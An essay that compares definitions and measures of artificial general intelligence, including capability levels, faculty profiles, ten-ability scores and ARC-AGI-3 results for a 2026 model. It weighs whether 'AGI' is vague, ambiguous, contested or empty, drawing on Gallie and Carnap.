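In 2023, Morris and her colleagues proposed levels of AGI that separate how well a system does a task from how many tasks it can do that well. A "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult at most tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that AlphaGo is a narrow "Virtuoso" under this scheme, while the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below "Competent".

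The levels are neither circular nor mystical, but judges would need a list of tasks to apply them. "General" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and the scheme has no category between "general" and "narrow". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between the two. Both changes seem sensible, since breadth comes in degrees.

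The comparison with skilled adults can also be stricter than it looks. If "skilled adults" means people who have learned the task, a "Competent" AGI has to translate as well as the median translator, do accounts as well as the median accountant, and meet the same standard on most of the other tasks on the list. No human can do that, so a machine could do a wider range of tasks well than any person and still not be "Competent".

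Goldfeder and colleagues call this kind of definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform so well at so many things. But the list of human tasks is finite, and somebody does each task with a finite brain, so a finite number of brains can do them all. Building one system that does everything on the list might be extremely expensive, but that is a different objection from saying that no finite amount of resources would be enough.

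In March 2026 a Google DeepMind group that included Morris and Legg published a successor. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic ones:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
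- executive functions such as planning

The last two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on the other eight. Testers would give the same private tests of each faculty to a system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten numbers instead of a single score.

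Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. It does beat half of the sample at each faculty, but not the same half each time. Suppose that people's scores follow bell curves and that any two faculties correlate at 0.5, which is about the usual figure for mental tests. The share of people who are above the median in all of n faculties is then

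$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

For ten faculties, that is one person in eleven above the median in all ten and, by symmetry, one in eleven below it in all ten. A system at the median in every faculty would therefore dominate only about 9 per cent of people, and about the same share would dominate it. If the system were instead at the 99th percentile in every faculty, at most one person in ten could beat it in even one.

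Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would count as AGI, so judges could agree on all ten numbers and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. They also can't produce the numbers yet, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

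### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They then replace this description with a list of tasks drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. The theory has g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as mentally rotating a shape, at the bottom.

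Hendrycks and colleagues give a system up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, and 100 points means AGI. They tested GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
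| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
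| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The equal weights look arbitrary, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable. But GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it scores higher overall with any weights that count at least one of those seven. The weights also can't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because that requires full marks on all ten.

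They do affect how far away a failing system seems. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, treats them as one. If we merge them and weight the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to 61. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a total can hide a serious gap, since a system that scored 90 but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia.

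Requiring full marks fits badly with the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points represents somebody who has mastered all ten areas, not just anyone with a college degree. A machine could therefore match most well-educated adults and still not pass.

Two graders would probably agree fairly well about a given system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of setting a fixed exam, and they expect people to do the grading themselves. Graders might differ by a few points over writing, but they would hardly differ over whether a model remembers a conversation from that morning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for saying whom it compares machines with. It also finds a gap, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system that acts only when prompted can qualify.

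### Borders drawn around human minds

A deeper objection is that the ten abilities come from how people differ from each other. Psychologists separated visual processing from memory because some people are good at one and not the other. The abilities of artificial minds may not separate in the same way. Burnell and colleagues accept this about their own list, and think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter in machines.

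The two lists of ten also differ, although both come from research on people. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues test social skills as parts of other abilities rather than as a separate category. They also leave out smell, touch and control of movement, which are on McGrew's list, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

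The borders matter most when a machine does something in an unfamiliar way. Models that can't store new memories can often manage by keeping a very long text in view or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that the workarounds create an illusion of generality. But their tests of GPT-5 used a mode that can reason through a problem at length before answering, and it isn't obvious why that reasoning should count as part of the system when looking something up doesn't.

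Their reason is that the workarounds are inefficient and fail on tasks that take days or weeks. If so, a test of week-long tasks would reveal the problem, and nobody would have to decide which parts of the machine are really its own. If the machine passed such a test, it would be hard to say what it lacked. Separate tests of memory are still useful for predicting where a machine will fail, but they are less convincing as part of a definition, because a machine that remembers things in an unusual way still remembers them.

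| Definition | Uses "intelligence" or a synonym? | Requires something impossible? | Would two judges agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | Only if they count work in the same way |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Yes | No | Not without a list of tasks |
| About $100 billion in profits | No | No | Usually, but about the wrong thing |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | No | No | Only if they use the same tasks |
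| Burnell and colleagues' profiles | No | No | On the profile, once the tests exist, but there is no pass mark |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | No | No | Roughly |

Pinker's charge of circularity applies to only one of the six definitions, and his charge of mysticism to none. The definitions' main weakness is that most leave something important for judges to fill in.

### Huang, Brockman and the AGI Society

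OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Huang then said that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither defined AGI, but Brockman had done so before in *The OpenAI Mission*, a blog post he wrote with Ilya Sutskever, using almost the same definition as OpenAI's charter. If he was still using that definition, he was claiming that Astra does most paid work better than people do.

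The AGI Society's report of 10 September doesn't contain the evidence such a claim would need. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer, and 41.4 per cent on a test called AutomationBench. None of these figures measures how many jobs Astra does better than the people who now do them, and a great deal of paid work isn't done at a computer.

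The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, and found that none is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed.

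Some of the proposals are much more demanding than a written exam. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited these tasks in his reply to Huang.

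The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a possible solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it. Even if the proof is right, it is better evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do between them than of what Astra can do alone.

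### Two scores on one day

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it uses.

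ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. They come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the other, the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and can compress a history that grows too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

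| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with effort set to "none" than at maximum effort without the adapter, so what it could remember mattered more than how long it thought. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness made an earlier model look worse than it was. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

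The right score depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on that harness, and *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people, including TNW's own reporters, wrongly compared this with Astra's 99.9 instead of Astra's 62.7. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, because people remember their thinking from one move to the next. Few would do well at these games if they forgot everything after each move except what was on a notepad.

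Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this is awkward because a better harness then makes a model more intelligent, as though picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. ARC Prize is stricter and expects a future AGI to solve the games even with the standard harness.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is demanding because it excludes people who gave up on a level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

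ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI", and it warned when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. If an AGI must be able to learn any human skill, a bad score on these games would be evidence that Astra isn't one, but a good score is little evidence that it can learn other skills. The computer scientist Ben Recht made a harsher version of this point about the first ARC test, which he called "so specific and weird" in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

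### The argument in Nature

In February 2026, seven months before Huang, four academics claimed in a comment in Nature that AGI was here. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran Turing tests with Jones) and the philosopher and data scientist David Danks. Unlike Huang, they explained what they meant, starting from a common informal definition under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.

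They said this doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking, or superintelligence, according to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California. No person knows everything, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine.

They sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The middle one requires gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They concluded that the best language models had reached the middle tier, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

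This doesn't answer Pinker, and they didn't mean it to. They say it is coherent to hold that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, but they set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. A reader quotes the passage in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who replied in the same comments, thought the definition shifted. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it a bias in favour of humans when critics say that some human tasks involve moving about. Their example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis didn't reduce his intelligence. They could answer Story by counting only non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, but then they should say so at the start.

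Will Conner thought a general intelligence might have to form its own goals. In their Nature comment, Chen and colleagues don't require this, and they compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question. Pinker should agree with them, since he thinks goals always come from outside. But OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a model could be generally intelligent by the Nature comment's standard without being AGI by OpenAI's.

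Tim Maudlin revived Block's objection about a giant look-up table. He added that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know about the behaviour's origin. We normally recognise fruit at a glance, but we would look harder if we knew that many people were making convincing imitations. He is right that we should look harder at machines. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, which assumes that language models are unintelligent.

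The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question more than to the answer. It criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

### Facts, thresholds and meanings

We can sort these disagreements by asking which would remain if everyone involved had seen Astra attempt every task they care about. The factual ones would disappear. Marcus and Huang would know whether Astra manages eight of the ten tasks. We would also know Astra's scores on the ten abilities defined by Hendrycks and colleagues. Their website, *A Definition of AGI*, reports scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

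Disagreements about thresholds would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks, Marcus and Brundage require eight out of ten, and Chen and colleagues say that any exact line is arbitrary. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas sets a very low threshold. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas thinks a system's generality is independent of its level of ability, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely put a sentence together. By that standard, AGI existed several years before Huang said it had been achieved.

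Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first is a poor objection to calling Astra human-level, because a machine can be human-level without doing anything Goertzel can't. Musser reports that many people now use "AGI" to mean something superhuman, which makes it easy to confuse that threshold with the human-level one.

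The other disagreements are about what the word means, and more testing wouldn't end them. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. Chen and colleagues think this is irrelevant, because a chess master who took ten years to learn plays no worse than one who took one. ARC Prize partly agrees with Bach, since its definition mentions efficiency, but it measures efficiency by the number of actions. Astra beats people on that measure but not on energy. ARC Prize estimates that a brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game, while Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000.

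Memory is the clearest case. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for storing new memories and considered that enough to rule out AGI. David Duffy, another reader at Daily Nous, compares language models with people who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that prevents them from keeping new memories. He doesn't think such patients lack general intelligence. Someone could accept every score in the table and still agree with him.

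## A vague concept or an empty one: keep, replace or drop the term

If two people accept every test result for a system and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, they disagree about the word. People can have such disagreements about words that aren't meaningless. They argue about which men are bald, whether a tomato is a fruit and which countries are democracies, because "bald" is vague, "fruit" is ambiguous and "democracy" is, according to some philosophers, essentially contested. "AGI" might be like any of these words, or it might be empty, as Pinker said.

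### Vague like "bald" or ambiguous like "fruit"

A vague word clearly applies to some things and clearly doesn't apply to others, with doubtful cases in between. If "AGI" is only vague, people should agree about the extremes, and they mostly do. Nobody thinks Deep Blue was an AGI, and almost everyone would accept a machine that did all human mental work better than any person. We should also be able to order the rival definitions from lenient to strict, so that any system meeting one definition also meets every more lenient one. Morris and colleagues' levels can be ordered this way, since any "Expert" system is also "Competent".

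Definitions of AGI from different sources often differ in more than strictness. One system might outperform people at most paid work but be unable to remember the previous day. Another might match a well-educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities but be no better than that adult at surgery or law. The first would meet only OpenAI's definition and the second only Hendrycks and colleagues', so neither definition is stricter than the other.

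The term "AGI" looks more ambiguous than vague or empty. Cooks and botanists mean different things by "fruit", and an argument about whether a tomato is a fruit usually ends when each side says which meaning it is using. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement: performing tasks, replacing workers, reaching a level in a scheme, having a profile of mental abilities, or learning efficiently. It then applies them to a hypothetical claim that the systems of 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

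The claim can hold if AGI is defined by results on tasks and the tasks are varied enough. It fails if AGI requires an adult's full range of abilities, because those systems were very poor at storing long-term memories. It also fails if AGI means efficient learning, since the best competition entry of 2025 solved only 24 per cent of a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The claim sounds convincing because it sets a demanding standard, the well-educated adult, but requires systems to meet it only on "many" tasks.

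One person invented this claim, chose the definitions and scored them, and AI systems have improved greatly since. But the argument holds as long as at least one system meets some of the definitions and not others.

### Contested like "democracy"

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or referees, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on aim. Each team's supporters call it the champions, know that others disagree, and try to win them over. Gallie thought people argue about art and democracy in a similar way. In the case of democracy, some people care most about the power to vote out a government, while others care more about equal access to office or citizens' continuous participation.

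For Gallie, a word is essentially contested when people use it to praise a complex achievement whose parts they can rank differently. The achievement can also change in ways nobody can foresee, and each side knows that others use the word differently. He added two conditions to distinguish such disputes from confusion. All sides must accept the authority of some original example, as the teams in his skittles analogy all model their play on the same earlier team. It must also be plausible that competition between the sides helps sustain or improve the achievement.

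*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that "general intelligence" has several of these features, but leaves open whether the disputants share an original example. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats sharing one as the key to Gallie's theory, though other interpreters give it less weight. The obvious candidate for a shared example is the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise its range of abilities, Chollet how quickly it learns, and OpenAI the work it can do, much as the skittles teams emphasise speed or aim. But Goldfeder and colleagues deny that the human mind has any special authority here, and Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't mention it. Gallie's theory therefore fits only part of the dispute.

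We could test whether a word is contested or just ambiguous by giving each meaning its own name. Cooks and botanists would probably accept this, but people who disagree about what democracy is wouldn't, because each side thinks its own meaning is the right one. Some people in the AGI dispute also care which meaning gets the word. Goldfeder and colleagues respond to the complaint that they are arguing about semantics by saying that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal. But people may also fight over a word because money depends on it, as it did in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. If the arguments die down once nobody stands to gain from them, they were probably about people's interests.

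### Is the concept empty?

The term "AGI" has some meaning, even if people disagree about its definition. Someone who heard that a company had built an AGI would expect it to summarise a contract, plan a trip and learn a card game, and would feel cheated if it only played chess. This counts against Mueller's (2024) description of AGI as "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes", quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). If the concept were meaningless, people who use the word wouldn't agree even about extreme cases, and hearing that a machine was an AGI would tell us nothing about it.

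"AGI" can have a meaning and still be useless for a particular comparison, just as "tall" doesn't help a basketball coach choose between his players. The term distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from Deep Blue much better than it distinguishes Astra from the next model.

The evidence therefore fits ambiguity best, with each of the meanings also vague at its edges.

### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the approach to AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination is clear from far away, but once people get close they can disagree about whether they have arrived, because the region has no obvious edge. Vacaville, for example, is in one of the nine counties that planners usually include, but it is more than 50 miles from San Francisco. On this view, we would expect disagreement about AGI to grow as machines got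 close, so the growing disagreement doesn't show that the concept was incoherent all along.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar point in *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point*. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term was new, AI was so far from any of them that the details hardly mattered, and people could use the term simply to contrast broad systems with narrow ones.

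A sceptic can answer that agreement about a distant goal proves little. Spanish expeditions agreed that El Dorado lay somewhere inland in South America, and it wasn't there. This is a fair warning, but AI researchers have kept building broader systems since Deep Blue. The explorers would have had better reason to continue if they had likewise kept finding richer cities on the way.

The sceptic can also deny that the goal was ever clear. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* mentions a survey from two decades ago that collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Irving's defenders could reply that the differences between definitions did no harm while no machine came close to meeting the more demanding ones.

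A stronger answer is that people who seemed to be pursuing one goal called AGI were pursuing several. Their goals could require the same early steps, just as drivers going from New York to San Francisco and to Los Angeles can both start by heading west but eventually need different roads. Toner's post explains why this wasn't obvious earlier. If AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, it might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, systems are far better at some things than at others, so they could meet one definition years before another.

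In Irving's comparison, a driver can end an argument about Vacaville by driving for another hour. Better machines would likewise end the argument about AGI if they became good at everything on everybody's list. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains. The comparison therefore explains disagreements about how good a system has to be, but not about what it has to be good at.

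### Carnap's method for improving a concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed replacing loose concepts, one at a time, with more exact ones, a method he called explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four qualities he wanted in a replacement, all matters of degree.

- Similarity: it should still do the job that people wanted the old concept for.
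- Exactness: it should have clearer rules of use than the old one.
- Fruitfulness: it should help people to state laws and to connect the subject with other knowledge.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three allow.

A new concept's similarity to the old one can conflict with its fruitfulness. People once counted whales as fish. When biologists excluded them, the concept of fish became somewhat less similar to the old one but more fruitful, because whales have lungs and warm blood and so are much more like cows than cod.

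Sometimes the best replacement for a concept that seems to lead to nonsense is two concepts. If a footprint raises the probability that the gardener is the thief from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, it confirms his guilt in the sense of making it more likely, but not in the sense of making it likely. Carnap himself mixed up these two senses in parts of the first edition of his book on probability. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other one. This absurd result disappears once we see that some of the assumptions concern one sense and some the other.

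The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that loose language often creates the problem. Strawson's worry applies to AGI. If a translator asks whether machines will take her job, telling her how fast they learn puzzles doesn't answer her question. But this is a reason to reject only replacements that lose what she wanted to know, which is why Carnap asked that a replacement be similar to the original concept.

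Carnap allowed a concept to have different replacements for different purposes, and didn't think only one was correct. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that a definition of AGI might help people settle claims, share a vocabulary, forecast progress or take precautions. A regulator who wants early warning of danger should accept a definition that causes some false alarms, but a judge enforcing a contract shouldn't.

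### Replacing AGI or dropping it

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to do any human task better than people and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by learning speed. A system could qualify without already being good at everything, for example if it needed a week's training to outdo surgeons and another week to outdo lawyers.

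Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, but their own is hard to assess. Nobody can time a system on every task, so testers have to choose which tasks to include, and Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't yet said what counts as useful or important. They think this is largely a separate issue, but it can change the result. A system that learned to trade shares in a day but took years to learn to comfort a child would do well if testers chose tasks by profit and badly if they chose tasks that matter to parents. Goldfeder and colleagues also object to tying benchmarks to human performance, but showing that a system exceeds people requires measuring people.

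Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. They deny that intelligence fits on a single scale, and they think the sequence makes people expect a stage when machines are about as capable as humans all round. They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people waiting for that stage could be caught off guard by a system that is superhuman at some things and poor at others. They prefer to call intelligence "familiar" or "strange" according to how much it resembles ours, so that dogs count as more familiar than octopuses, and AI as stranger than either.

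Their warning is good, but the word "strange" gives a buyer or a lawmaker very little information about what a system can do. They also keep a concept of general intelligence. They say there is no sharp break between narrow and general, but a term can lack a sharp boundary and still have meaning, as "bald" does.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal. They think the term makes people believe they agree when they don't, and lets developers use a system's supposed generality to put off hard decisions. For example, a company that sells a system as suitable for everything may never say what conditions it should be tested under. They recommend many specific goals instead, with more disciplines and communities involved in choosing them.

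Their case relies partly on the value judgements in existing definitions. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that OpenAI's definition ranks economically valuable work above other work, which would exclude a parent's care for a baby at home. Another proposed test is whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Leaving out physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, ranks mental work above physical work. *Unsocial Intelligence* holds that people disagree about AGI because they have different values. It considers this disagreement normal and doesn't treat such choices as mistakes.

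That seems right, but it doesn't make the concept incoherent. "Health" also involves a judgement about which conditions are good for people, but doctors can still measure blood pressure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a better definition might avoid some of the problems they describe. They would still reject AGI as a goal, because they prefer many goals to one and think the word encourages hype however well people define it. They could be right about this even if the concept were clear, so their argument gives Pinker little support.

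### Keeping the word

People could instead keep the term and say what they mean each time they use it. A company might claim that its system does the desk work in 200 listed occupations at least as well as the median person paid to do it, without supervision and for less than that person's wage. This claim specifies the tasks, the standard and the cost, so others could test it. Cost matters because a machine that translated as well as a professional but at ten times the price would not put translators out of work. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, similarly calls for clearer milestones in response to a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition.

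The drawback is that journalists and investors may repeat the word and leave out the conditions. No option does best on all of Carnap's criteria.

| Option | Similar to the old concept? | Exact? | Fruitful for what? | Simple? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "AGI" with no further details | Yes | No | Contrasting broad systems with narrow ones | Yes |
| "AGI" with tasks, standard and cost | Mostly | Yes | Contracts, laws and forecasts | No |
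| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Partly, but it concerns learning more than doing | Not until someone says which tasks matter | Comparing how fast systems learn | Fairly |
| No narrow–general–super sequence | Partly, since generality remains a matter of degree | No | Noticing uneven abilities | No |
| Many specific goals | No | Yes, if each goal is | Designing and testing products | Each goal is, but the list isn't |

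The option in the first row deserves more respect than it usually gets. Carnap thought a concept needed replacing only when it wasn't exact enough for the purpose at hand, and many purposes don't need much exactness. A student choosing a career can reasonably wonder whether machines will do most office work within 20 years without first defining "most". Toner points out that "love" and "justice" are fuzzy too. In the first post on her Substack, she preferred "human-level AI" to "AGI" because it sounds vaguer.

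Adopting an exact definition too early can also do harm, because people tend to pick something easy to count, such as profits.

A rough word stops being useful when people need to distinguish between systems that are all borderline cases. Toner therefore suggests using more specific terms for today's AI, and "superintelligence" for systems far beyond it, which are still distant enough for a vague word to help. "Superintelligence" may not stay useful in this way, now that the American government is using "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

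How vague a term can be also depends on who is using it. The Pentagon committee that Congress set up to prepare for AGI can start with a rough idea, because it has to consider many possible systems. Microsoft needed a much more exact definition for its contract.
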